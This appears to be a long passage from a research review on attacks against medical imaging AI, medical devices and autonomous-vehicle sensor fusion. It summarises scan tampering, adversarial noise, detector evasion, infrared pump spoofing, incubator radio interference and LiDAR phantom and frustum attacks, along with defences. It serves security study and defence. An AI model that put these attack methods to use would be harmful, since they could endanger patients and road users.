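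Byra and colleagues suggest training models on images made with varied settings, or on the raw echoes, which would avoid the reconstruction step. They tested neither idea. Varied training images seem more practical, since they would also help models handle ordinary differences between scanners.

### Tampering with stored scans

Hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system, a network with a central server from which doctors retrieve images. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested how well one hospital protected this network. With the hospital's permission, they secretly attached a small device to a CT scanner's network connection in 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images.

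The hospital's system sent the scan unencrypted, even over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted. Within ten minutes, the researchers had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. According to Mirsky and colleagues, hospitals commonly leave this internal traffic unencrypted, partly because old equipment doesn't support encryption. A quick search also found 842 archive servers exposed to the internet, which made them even easier to reach. These findings are from 2019, so they are a poor guide to how well hospitals protect scans today.

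Researchers wanted to see what an intruder could do with a scan, so they trained neural networks to add lung tumours to CT images or remove them. Three radiologists then read 70 altered scans and 30 genuine ones.

| Change to the scan | Wrong diagnosis before a warning | Wrong diagnosis after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour added | 99% | 60% |
| Tumour removed | 94% | 87% |

An AI screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered. The radiologists' results are more alarming because they show that a human check may not help when the image contains a convincing fake tumour. Warning the radiologists about the tampering helped much less with removed tumours than with added ones, probably because a removed tumour leaves nothing suspicious to examine.

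Ultrasound may be somewhat harder to falsify in this way. A sonographer watches the live image and may remember a lump that later disappears from the archive. A false lump in a saved clip would also have to move and change shape convincingly across many frames. Mirsky and colleagues worked only with CT, so their success rates don't apply directly to ultrasound.

One report attributes 56% of cyber attacks on healthcare to insiders. The figure covers all kinds of attacks, so it is weak evidence about who would falsify an image, but it does show that protecting a hospital only from outsiders would leave it exposed to many attacks.

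### Noise that looks like normal speckle

An attacker who wants to deceive only the AI model can make a much subtler change. In their thyroid study, Dietrich and McShannon attacked a model that outlines nodules, and measured its accuracy with the Dice score:

Dice score = 2 × shared area / (area of the model's outline + area of the radiologist's outline)

If the two outlines each cover 1,000 pixels and share 760 of them, the score is 0.76. The model averaged the same score on 31 unaltered test images, each of a different nodule.

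The first attack strengthened the image's natural grain, or speckle, mainly around the edge of the nodule. The second slightly disturbed medium-sized texture patterns across the whole image. Dietrich and McShannon then tried three defences that don't retrain the model but change the image before the model outlines the nodule. The table shows the average Dice scores.

| Defence | Unaltered image | Speckle attack | Texture attack |
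|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Smoothing the image | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Averaging results from randomly resized and blurred copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Combining results from varied copies, with more weight where they agree | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

All three defences clearly helped against the speckle attack, but the best, smoothing, recovered only about 36% of the lost accuracy. None made a statistically significant difference against the texture attack. With smoothing, the model found more of the nodule but also included more healthy tissue, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Dietrich and McShannon suggest that the disturbed texture is too similar to normal tissue for a simple filter to separate them.

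The damage varied greatly between nodules. The speckle attack lowered the score by 0.04 for one and 0.78 for another. The share of pixels labeled correctly, a simpler measure, fell only from 95% to 92% and would have hidden most of this damage. Most of the image lies outside the nodule, so a model can miss much of the nodule and still label most pixels correctly.

Doctors use a nodule's size to help decide whether to take a biopsy, so an outline that is too small could delay a cancer diagnosis. The doctor can compare the outline with the image, though, and a badly misplaced outline is easier to notice than a wrong label. In the speckle attack, the altered images scored 0.94 out of 1 on a software measure of visual similarity to the originals. This suggests the change is subtle, but only a test with radiologists would show whether they would notice it.

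The attack software also judged each attempt by comparing the model's outline with the radiologist's correct one, which a real attacker would not usually have. This gave the attack an advantage, and Dietrich and McShannon describe it as a worst case. However, their attacker did not try to get around the defences.

A general-purpose attack with the same limit of 500 queries lowered the score by only 0.01. This comparison is not quite fair and may exaggerate the advantage of designing attacks for ultrasound, because the general-purpose method changes one pixel at a time and so could try fewer than 1% of the image's 65,536 pixels. Comparing the speckle attack with random speckle of the same strength would be more informative.

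### Attacks prepared on another model

A hospital might notice if an attacker sent hundreds of strange queries to its AI system. The attacker could avoid detection by preparing the attack on a different model and hoping it also works on the hospital's.

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) tested attacks on models that analyse microscope images of tissue. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. The researchers used one foundation model to calculate a single faint noise pattern, which substantially reduced the accuracy of that model and of six others whose inner workings they had not used. An attacker could add the same pattern to many images without recalculating it for each patient.

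If several ultrasound products relied on the same foundation model, they might share a weakness of this kind, but there seems to be no comparable published test of an ultrasound foundation model. The pathology result is a good reason to run one, though the outcome could differ because ultrasound images vary much more with the operator and the scanner's settings than pathology images do.

An attacker might also copy the AI model they want to deceive. *Migration of Deep Learning Models Across Ultrasound Scanners* examines how a "perpetrator" machine could copy the abilities of a model on a "victim" machine. The copy was 97% accurate even when the two machines had different probes. This is mainly a commercial threat, but a good copy would also let an attacker practise attacks without contacting the hospital. The copier needs suitable scans from the second machine, which can be expensive to collect.

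### Who would profit from a false scan?

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argue that money is the most likely motive for such attacks. In their hypothetical examples, a doctor alters images so that an insurer's AI approves an unnecessary operation, an insurer alters them to avoid paying for treatment, and a drug company makes tumours appear to shrink during a trial.

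Medical fraud is common. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $272 billion in the United States in 2011. They also mention a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. That fraud needed no adversarial examples, and the main objection to their argument is that a dishonest doctor can simply exaggerate a diagnosis on the bill.

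They reply that insurers will probably start to require confirmation from AI. A doctor could then submit another patient's scan, but medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect the swap. Adding faint noise to the right patient's scan would leave it identifiable as that patient's. The doctor could also choose borderline cases, where experts disagree and it would be hard to prove the AI result wrong. This makes the fraud plausible, but mainly where a payment depends directly on an AI result.

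Finlayson and colleagues tested such noise on models that detect eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. The models were 88% to 95% accurate on normal images, but white-box attacks reduced accuracy to zero for all three. When the researchers prepared the attack on a separate model of the same design, accuracy fell to 0.01% for eye disease, 15.1% for collapsed lungs and 37.9% for skin cancer. Real attackers might not know the design, though the researchers note that developers of medical AI often start from the same few published models.

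### Easy to attack, but also easy to detect?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested the same three kinds of images in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* and reached a more reassuring conclusion, although they also found medical models easy to deceive. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range was usually enough, while attacks on ordinary photographs often needed more than 8/255. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the figure for photographs comes from attacks that aim for one particular wrong answer among many.

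But the attacks were also easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on the medical model's internal values, and the best types had an AUC above 98% for all four attacks tested. On ordinary photographs, similar detectors often scored below 80% against some attacks. The researchers think this is because a medical model normally responds to a small area, such as a lesion. The noise made it respond to irrelevant parts of the image, which produced internal values that stood out.

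Even a very good detector of altered scans could be hard to use in a hospital if attacks are rare. If 10 of 100,000 scans have been altered, a detector that catches 98% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of normal scans would raise about 2,000 false alarms to find about 10 altered ones, and staff might soon start to ignore it.

The attackers in these tests also made no effort to avoid detection. Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, designed attacks to evade detectors by keeping the diagnostic model's internal values close to those for normal images. The AUC of most detectors fell from nearly 100% to below 80%, and the attacks still changed the diagnosis in at least 86% of cases. The attacker knew the diagnostic model's inner workings but not which detector the hospital used.

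This largely overturns the reassuring conclusion, at least for a skilled attacker with access to the model. The detectors might still stop someone who uses a standard attack and doesn't try to evade detection. Defenders can also adapt. In one test on chest X-rays, a detector's AUC fell from 100% to zero, meaning it scored every altered image as more normal than every genuine one. A defender who knew this could look for images that are suspiciously typical.

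Newer attacks may not add noise to the pixels. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image generator to create plausible variations of an X-ray that mislead the model. Neither this work nor the detection studies used ultrasound.

### Infusion pumps and incubators

Some medical devices act on a sensor reading without waiting for a doctor. They often use simple control software instead of an AI model, but a false signal can mislead them too.

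An infusion pump pushes medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate. Some pumps check the rate by counting falling drops, each of which briefly weakens an infrared beam. Park, Son and colleagues (2016), in *This ain’t your dose*, showed that an attacker can overwhelm the receiver with extra infrared light. The pump then counts no drops and speeds up. If the attacker varies the light, the pump can count drops that don't exist and slow down.

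In ten-minute laboratory tests, Park and colleagues made a pump deliver up to 3.33 times the intended amount, or as little as 0.65 times, without setting off the alarm. They could cause an overdose on only one of the two pumps they tested, and only at lower flow rates. The other pump's drop counter was just as easy to overwhelm, but its pumping speed did not depend on the counter in the same way. This is good evidence that the design of the whole device matters as much as the sensor.

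The researchers suggest enclosing the sensor to block outside light. The pump could also raise an alarm if the light is brighter than its own lamp could produce. Or it could switch the lamp off briefly at random moments, because any light the sensor still detects must come from another source.

An attacker might be able to harm a patient without deceiving a sensor. SoS-VO's *Hackers Could Increase Medication Doses Through Infusion Pump Flaws* reports that McAfee researchers found several software flaws that an intruder on a hospital network could exploit to make a B. Braun pump give a double dose, though the attack was difficult in practice. In 2025, Lu and colleagues described an attack that could also cause a wrong dose by flooding an open-source syringe pump with traffic (summarized in IVTEAM's *Infusion pump cybersecurity issues*).

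Incubators for newborn babies use temperature sensors whose very weak electrical signals have to be strengthened by an amplifier. Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) found in *Trick or Heat?* that radio interference can make the amplifier produce a steady false voltage. The incubator treats this as a change in temperature, and if the false reading is too low, it turns up the heat.

Tu and colleagues heated an incubator to 38.5 °C or cooled it to 29 °C from less than 2 metres away without triggering its temperature alarms. Both temperatures can endanger a baby. The attacker first has to see the temperature display or the heating light to adjust the signal, so an attack is more likely to come from someone in or near the ward. The researchers also built a prototype circuit that detects the interference, so that the incubator's software can treat the reading as unreliable. A separate thermometer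 might also reveal the error, unless the interference affected it too.

### Has anyone attacked a patient this way?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone harming a patient by deceiving medical AI or sending a false signal to a medical sensor. The experiments described here used stored images, a dummy and laboratory equipment. Babies have died in overheated incubators, but the deaths that Tu and colleagues cite resulted from malfunctions. In one case the alarm sounded, but the nurses did not hear it in the noisy ward.

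The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring. If someone removed a tumour from a scan, the result would probably look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and few hospitals would have reason to investigate. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners store a hash of each image as soon as they create it. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and almost any later change to the image would produce a different code. Investigators could then show that someone had altered a scan, but not that someone had chosen misleading settings before the scanner created it.

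## Does combining sensors close these attack paths or open others?

Combining sensors closes some attack paths and opens others. If an attacker deceives only the LiDAR, data from a camera can reveal the error, which stops many simple attacks. But the software then has to handle the conflicting data, and an attacker can exploit how it does so. More elaborate attacks avoid the conflict by making the sensors produce matching false readings.

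### Joining data or joining decisions

Early fusion combines the sensors' data before any detector detects objects. For example, software might give each LiDAR point the colour of the matching camera pixel, and a single detector then locates pedestrians in the coloured points. Many newer systems first pass each sensor's data through its own neural network and then combine the resulting features, which some researchers call mid-level fusion.

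Late fusion joins decisions instead. One detector finds objects in the camera image, another finds them in the point cloud, and a final step compares the two lists. Khan and colleagues describe a common way to check whether two boxes mark the same object. The software projects the LiDAR box onto the image and calculates

overlap = area the boxes share / total area they cover

If each box covers 100 square centimetres of the image and they share 60, together they cover 140, and the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would treat them as two different objects.

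Early fusion depends on precise alignment in space and time, because a LiDAR point that lands on the wrong pixel gets the wrong colour. It also produces only one decision, so there is no other decision to check it against. Late fusion depends on each detector working well alone and on the rule for handling disagreements. Engineers can read and change that rule. Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) that this may be why the open driving systems Apollo and Autoware use late fusion.

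### Is one sensor enough, or must both agree?

Suppose that a LiDAR detector and a camera detector each miss 5% of real objects, and that their errors are independent, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. If a report from either sensor is enough, an object goes unreported only when both miss it:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If both must agree, a single miss loses the object:

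1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or 9.75%

Now suppose a removal attack raises the LiDAR's miss rate to 96%, about the rate Sato and colleagues measured at 60 km/h. In a separate injection attack, the LiDAR reports a phantom 90% of the time and the camera 1% of the time. The last row of the table adds a radar with the same error rates as the camera, and the system accepts an object if at least two of the three sensors report it.

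| Rule | Real objects missed, no attack | Real objects missed, removal attack on LiDAR | Phantoms accepted, injection attack on LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.25% | 4.8% | 90.1% |
| Both must agree | 9.75% | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Two of three, with radar | 0.7% | 9.4% | 1.8% |

A car with two sensors that brakes when either one detects an obstacle will brake for almost every phantom, while a car that brakes only when both detect one will drive into almost everything the attacker hides. Adding a third sensor helps a great deal, but only if the attack affects just one of the three.

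Real driving software is less crude. It can weigh each detector's confidence, and it can slow down on weak evidence but brake hard only on strong evidence. The trade-off remains, though, because any change that makes the car more likely to react to something only one sensor detects also makes it more likely to react to an object that isn't there.

Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, because fog can blind a camera and a LiDAR unit at the same time. If two sensors each miss 5% of objects and always miss the same ones, both fail together 5% of the time, 20 times the 0.25% expected from independent errors. An attacker can also choose conditions that weaken the other sensor, such as a dark road. If the camera misses 40% of pedestrians there, the either-sensor rule under the same LiDAR attack misses about 38% of them (0.96 × 0.40).

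### Fusion stops simple attacks

The best measurements in favour of fusion are in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The researchers added up to 200 false points to recorded LiDAR scans from the KITTI driving dataset, copying the pattern of a partly hidden car without taking the camera images into account. Detectors that used only LiDAR often reported a car just ahead. Three of the four camera-LiDAR detectors generally reported one in less than 5% of cases.

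The fourth, EPNet, was easy to deceive, probably more because it is a poor detector than because of a flaw in fusion. Nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues also conclude from published benchmarks that fusion makes attacks on a single sensor harder. If an attacker removes an object from the LiDAR data, for instance, the camera may still detect it.

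However, the protection depends on the design. In the *ATLAS* tests by Zhang, Panse and colleagues, a simulated attack removed every LiDAR point around a car. All nine detectors then nearly always missed the car, including the only one that also used camera images. Those images were intact, but the detector evidently could not find the car from them alone.

### False points that agree with the camera

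A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, because a small car nearby and a large one further away can fill the same part of the image. Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this with what they call a frustum attack. The frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off, is the region of space where the car outlined in the image could be. The attacker places false LiDAR points inside that region, in front of or behind a real car. The camera detects a car in that direction, so its image seems consistent with the false points.

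In one simulated example, a car 25 metres away returned 238 LiDAR points. The detector first finds a car in the image, then searches the LiDAR points in that direction. Adding 20 false points, scattered at random about 7 metres behind the car, made the detector place the car there and miss it at its true position. A vehicle following that car would calculate a gap of about 32 metres instead of 25, and might speed up.

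The attacker doesn't need to interfere with the camera or know which detector the car uses. Randomly scattered points worked about as well as points in the outline of a car, and for nearly all the detectors, the attack needed fewer than 20 points on average.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, three that used only LiDAR and four that combined it with a camera. Almost every car between 15 and 60 metres away was vulnerable to a false detection, although one detector did better beyond 40 metres. At 35 metres, the attack could also hide half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet.

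The researchers counted a car as vulnerable if any of the many combinations of point count and distance succeeded. An attacker on a road would have to pick a good combination without trying them all, so the success rate of a single attempt would be lower than these figures.

They also used a laser to place clusters of false points behind a real car and move them back and forth. The attack equipment was stationary, and the sensor was the VLP-16, which is unusually easy to predict. The simulated clusters had a spread of only 0.1 metres in distance, whereas randomised timing on the newer sensors that Sato and colleagues tested scattered false points by at least 1.5 metres. The scattered points would stay in line with the car but no longer form a compact cluster, so the attack would probably work much less well.

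According to Choi's *Cyber-Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles*, Miroslav Pajic, whose laboratory ran the study, sees little risk of someone setting up lasers to trick passing cars on a highway. He thinks military vehicles are much more likely targets, because attacking even one can be worth the effort.

Pajic's suggested remedy is a pair of cameras with overlapping views. Such stereo cameras calculate distance from how far an object shifts between the two images:

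distance = focal length in pixels × gap between cameras / shift in pixels

If two cameras are 12 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels, an object that shifts 7 pixels between their images is 12 metres away. The car could then detect the mismatch if the LiDAR placed the same object at 19 metres.

An attacker can also mislead stereo cameras. The software has to find the same detail in both images, and on a repeating pattern, such as stripes, several matches may fit almost equally well. If it picks the wrong stripe and calculates a shift of 4 pixels instead of 7, an object 12 metres away appears to be 21 metres away.

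In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control the distances that stereo cameras measure. On one commercial camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving set-up, half a second of false distances triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework, though they tested speeds of up to 40 km/h only in simulation. Stereo cameras would still make the frustum attack harder, because the attacker would have to produce the same wrong distance in two different ways.

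### One object that both sensors miss

The either-sensor rule works only if at least one sensor detects the obstacle. Cao, Wang and colleagues therefore designed objects that both the camera and the LiDAR would miss. Stickers change how an object looks but barely affect LiDAR, while shape affects both. A small bulge changes where the laser pulses land and how light and shadow fall in the image.

The researchers used a white-box method to alter the surfaces of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, then inserted them into 100 recorded road scenes. Each object was 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 40 km/h. An attack counted as successful only if the LiDAR detector and the camera detector both missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have detected it.

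The success rate was 100% for the cone and the bench, and at least 91% for the toy car. The calculated shape mattered far more than the amount of change. Random bumps of about the same size, just over 3 centimetres, hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. In a survey, 105 people generally rated the altered cone as innocent as a normal one.

Cao and colleagues checked the result with 3D-printed objects in two ways:

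- **Full size, LiDAR only.** The detector found an altered 75-centimetre cube in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size.
- **Scale model, both sensors.** On a miniature road about a seventh of real size, both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. They detected a normal cone at 19.

In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the normal one. The attack needs detailed knowledge of the car's software, but an object designed for one pair of detectors also deceived other pairs about 75% of the time. The researchers did not test camera and LiDAR together at full size.

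Radar might still detect such an object, but adding a third kind of sensor does not guarantee an independent check. Khan and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Zhu, Miao and colleagues in which adversarial objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at once.

Thermal and ordinary cameras can also share a weakness. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues made a patch that hides a person from both. A printed pattern would vanish in a thermal image, so the attack relies on the patch's outline, which is the same in both images because the material blocks body heat. The success rate was 73.33% against one type of detector and 69.17% against another. Each test used separate detectors for visible and thermal images, so the result applies most directly to late fusion.

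### A phantom for two sensors

Khan and colleagues propose the opposite attack, in which infrared laser light creates a false pedestrian in the camera image while false LiDAR points appear in the same place. They simulated it by pasting a pedestrian into a recorded KITTI image and adding a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR scan. The model detected the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74 and a real car in the same scene with a confidence of only 0.43. The researchers attribute the car's lower score to its distance.

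This is weak evidence about fusion. The researchers show one example, and their model was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a LiDAR-only detector. The false points could therefore explain the result without the pasted picture.

The simulation also leaves out the hardest steps, which are aligning the two false signals to within tens of milliseconds and producing a convincing pedestrian with infrared light. Khan and colleagues say that vehicle cameras have filters that block most infrared, but Zimmer and colleagues report that many lack such a filter. The attack may therefore be much more likely to work on some cars than on others.

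### When fusion follows one sensor

An attacker may not need to deceive every sensor in a fusion model. In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked camera-LiDAR models through the camera alone, even though LiDAR supplies the distances and usually contributes more to 3D detection. A patch on a vehicle could stop a fusion model from detecting the vehicle.

Models appear to depend even more on cameras when the other sensor is radar, which returns far fewer points than LiDAR. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes, attacking one sensor at a time. The table shows how much mean average precision fell for the two models that detect objects, CRN and RADIANT, under the strongest version of each attack.

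| Attack | CRN | RADIANT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: vertical motion blur | 25% | 25% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 8% | 4% |
| Radar: 50% extra false points | 7% | 2% |
| Radar: 70% of points missing | 3% | 3% |

The blur resembles what loud sound can cause in a camera with a moving stabiliser. Even the mildest blur reduced RADIANT's score by about 20%.

The other three models estimate distances, and blur affected some of them much more. One had an average error of about 2 metres, which rose to 7 metres under the mildest vertical blur and to more than 10 metres under the strongest. Wrong radar distances raised its average error only to about 2.3 metres.

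Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. The object detectors typically look for possible objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match one of them. A false radar point in an empty part of the image therefore has little effect. But the same design limits how much radar can help when the image is too blurred for the detector to find a possible object.

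The comparison is somewhat uneven because no common scale exists for comparing a blurred image with missing radar points. The radar attacks also were not designed to produce a particular wrong answer. An attacker who placed false radar points in line with a real car, as in the frustum attack, might do more damage.

Models that combine thermal and visible-light images can fail in a similar way. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues found that a heat lamp reduced the accuracy of two such models.

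### A delay that breaks the match

Combining sensors creates an attack path based on timing. The software has to match camera images with LiDAR scans from the same moment, so an attacker can cause errors by delaying one sensor's data, even if the data is accurate. For example, an attacker can add enough false points or shapes to slow down the software that processes that data.

A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second, so if its LiDAR data is a second old, everything beside the road is about 14 metres out of place relative to the current camera image. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in a test on nuScenes, BEVFusion, a widely used model that combines camera and LiDAR features, missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

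This attack needs much less precision than injecting a phantom, since the attacker doesn't have to put anything in a particular place. Earlier attacks on single sensors sometimes caused delays of more than 8 seconds. But the BEVFusion test is one simulated example, and that model is unusually sensitive to late LiDAR data. A car could also compare its sensors' timestamps and stop using a stream that has fallen behind.

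### Few attacks have faced fusion

Most attack studies don't test sensor fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out where the vehicle is). Researchers had evaluated only 4 of them, about 7%, under sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues, who chose their papers differently, found 7 studies of attacks on fusion systems among 48. In at least three of those seven, the attacks interfered with only one sensor.

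The gap makes published success rates hard to apply to a vehicle with several sensors. When Sato and colleagues made a pedestrian disappear at 60 km/h, for instance, they measured the output of a LiDAR detector. A camera might still have detected the pedestrian, and the outcome would then have depended on the fusion software.

The gap is partly due to cost, because researchers who attack two sensors at once need more equipment and have to synchronise it. Companies also rarely let outsiders examine their fusion software. Khan and colleagues also blame a habit of assuming that fusion is secure. Sixteen of the 48 papers proposed a defence that uses several sensors, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

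### Do conflicting sensors make cars less safe?

Even without attacks, carmakers disagree about whether extra sensors are worth having. In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that LiDAR and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention". He asked which sensor a car should follow when LiDAR or radar readings conflict with the cameras'. He added that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer, and that contention was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways.

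In 2022, Spencer Hallyburton discussed checking LiDAR against stereo cameras. He said that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding "what to do if it is found they are inconsistent" (quoted in Choi).

Tesla's most specific public evidence dates from 2021, when it began selling cars without radar. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, presented recordings in which the radar repeatedly lost track of a car braking hard and a bridge made a Tesla slow down unnecessarily. The camera-only software handled both situations more smoothly. But Tesla chose the examples, and they involved an older radar that could hardly measure height. LiDAR can easily tell a bridge from a stopped car, so the recordings are a poor argument against LiDAR.

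Removing the radar did not end false braking either. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after 354 complaints about unexpected braking in Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years, many of which had no radar. The complaints cannot show whether the problem became more or less common, but they show that a car can brake when nothing is in the way without a disagreement between different kinds of sensor.

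Waymo takes the opposite view and describes LiDAR and radar as a safety net for its cameras. It began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025, which undercuts Musk's claim about highways. Its main evidence is its crash record. Waymo's researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than they would expect from human drivers. This is impressive for the whole system, but Waymo also uses detailed maps and limits where its cars drive, so the figure doesn't measure LiDAR's contribution alone.

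Among other manufacturers, Xpeng dropped LiDAR from newer models but kept radar, while Rivian announced in December 2025 that it would add LiDAR to its R2.

The simple rules in the earlier table help show which parts of each position are right. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an object, adding LiDAR to a camera can never make it miss more objects, but can make it brake for more phantoms. If both sensors must agree, adding LiDAR can make the car miss more objects but can't add phantom braking. Musk is therefore right that an extra sensor can make a car worse in one respect, and under the first rule, an attacker who can inject LiDAR phantoms would make it much worse.

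If an attack makes the camera miss 96% of objects, a camera-only car misses them too, because it has no other sensor to detect them. With a working LiDAR and a rule that accepts a detection from either sensor, the car would miss 4.8%.

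## How far do laboratory results carry over to real roads, streets and hospitals?

A sensor can give a wrong reading without anyone coming to harm. If a LiDAR unit loses a pedestrian for a tenth of a second, the car's software still has the pedestrian's last position and will probably brake anyway. Tests of a detector alone therefore tend to overstate the danger on a road, although the software that uses the detector's output sometimes makes a small error worse. Laboratory results carry over better to hospitals, because someone who alters a stored scan doesn't have to track a moving target.

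### What an attack has to survive

In their review of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced how errors pass from a vehicle's sensors to its steering and brakes, and worked out the conditions under which one error leads to the next for each type of attack. For example, an attacker can make a car brake for a phantom only if the detector reports the false points as an object, the other sensors don't outweigh it, the tracker then accepts it, and the planner treats it as being in the way.

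An attack on a real road has to be precise, which is hard because the weather and light change and the attacker rarely knows the car's exact sensors and software. Some studies calculated ideal false LiDAR points in simulation, and it is unclear whether a real laser could place them accurately.

An attack also has to last longer than a single frame. Trackers often use a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be next and gives a surprising measurement only limited weight, so one bad frame changes little. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite a test in which keeping up a false prediction for six frames was much harder than causing one for a single frame.

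Finally, the error has to be close to the car, because the car doesn't need to brake hard for a distant phantom. But nearby objects are the hardest to fake or hide. In one study, objects that hid an obstacle from LiDAR at 5 metres became less effective as the obstacle got closer.

Even a lasting error close to the car may be harmless, depending on the surrounding traffic. Missing a stop sign matters most when another vehicle is crossing, and the effect of detecting another vehicle late depends on how fast the two are approaching each other.

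### How many scans does an attacker need?

The removal attack on a car at 60 km/h shows how much duration matters. Suppose the attack has to hide a pedestrian while the car drives from 110 metres away to 20 metres away. At 16.7 metres per second, those 90 metres take 5.4 seconds, or 54 scans at 10 scans a second. If the attack hides the pedestrian in 96% of scans, and each scan is independent of the others, the chance of hiding them in every scan is

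0.96⁵⁴ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%, which is much less alarming than 96%.

This is an illustration, not an experimental result. Sato and colleagues began measuring at 70 metres from the pedestrian, and the attack never failed between there and 30 metres. The 96% success rate applies only from 30 to 20 metres, a distance covered in about six scans. Since 0.96⁶ is about 0.78, their figures suggest a 78% chance of hiding the pedestrian all the way to 20 metres.

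The scans are not fully independent, either, because if the attacker's aim slips, several scans in a row will probably show the pedestrian. Suppose the attack works or fails in blocks of six scans. The 54 scans then contain only nine independent chances to fail, so the probability of hiding the pedestrian in all of them is 0.96⁹, or about 0.69. That is higher than if every scan were independent, but each failure leaves the pedestrian visible for more than half a second.

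The tracker can help either side:

- **It may ignore a brief detection.** Detectors sometimes report things that aren't there, so a tracker may wait for a second detection before it accepts an object. If it needs two in a row, the attacker's chance of success over 54 independent scans rises from 11% to about 92%.
- **It may remember the pedestrian.** If the car was already tracking the pedestrian, the tracker can bridge a gap in the detections, typically for less than 3 seconds. A car at 60 km/h travels 50 metres in 3 seconds, so an attack that starts at 70 metres might have no effect until the car is 20 metres away.

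Injecting a phantom may take far fewer scans, because even a brief false obstacle can cause hard braking. Sato and colleagues injected a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h, with an average of about 1,000 points in the wall when the car was 20 to 30 metres away. They used an older sensor with a predictable scan pattern.

### Real cars remember signs

An attack can fool a detector without changing how the car drives. The clearest measurements of this gap come from tests of stickers on stop signs, an attack on ordinary cameras. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed altered signs from the road and used the measured detection rates in a driving simulator. The best attack succeeded 71% of the time against the detector alone, but none made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

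The attacks worked poorly at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, it needed about 15 metres to brake, and one detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The researchers then designed attacks that took the whole driving system into account, which raised the rate of violations by around 70%. The earlier failures were therefore partly due to poor attack design, which a better attacker could correct.

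In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from leading US brands. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The other two combinations worked reliably, so a car can still be vulnerable even when the average success rate is low.

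One likely reason is that these cars remember a sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect it, while a false sign has to succeed only once. If each of n chances is independent and the attack works with probability p,

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker with ten chances and a 50% success rate on each would hide a real sign about 0.1% of the time and show a false one about 99.9% of the time.

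Memory of this kind would also affect the infrared attacks on signs. The pattern that Zimmer and colleagues used to hide a sign worked in 85.7% of frames at 30 km/h. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in ten out of ten would be only about 21%. An attack that makes the car read a false speed limit might need to work in just one frame, although the car could read the real limit in another frame and would then have to choose between them.

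In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested persistence more directly in a simulator. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower on pedestrians' T-shirts. One pedestrian alone never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two who stood still, each wearing half the picture. When the two walked along at about the car's speed, they kept the pattern in view for longer and stopped the car in up to half the runs.

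### Small errors can also grow

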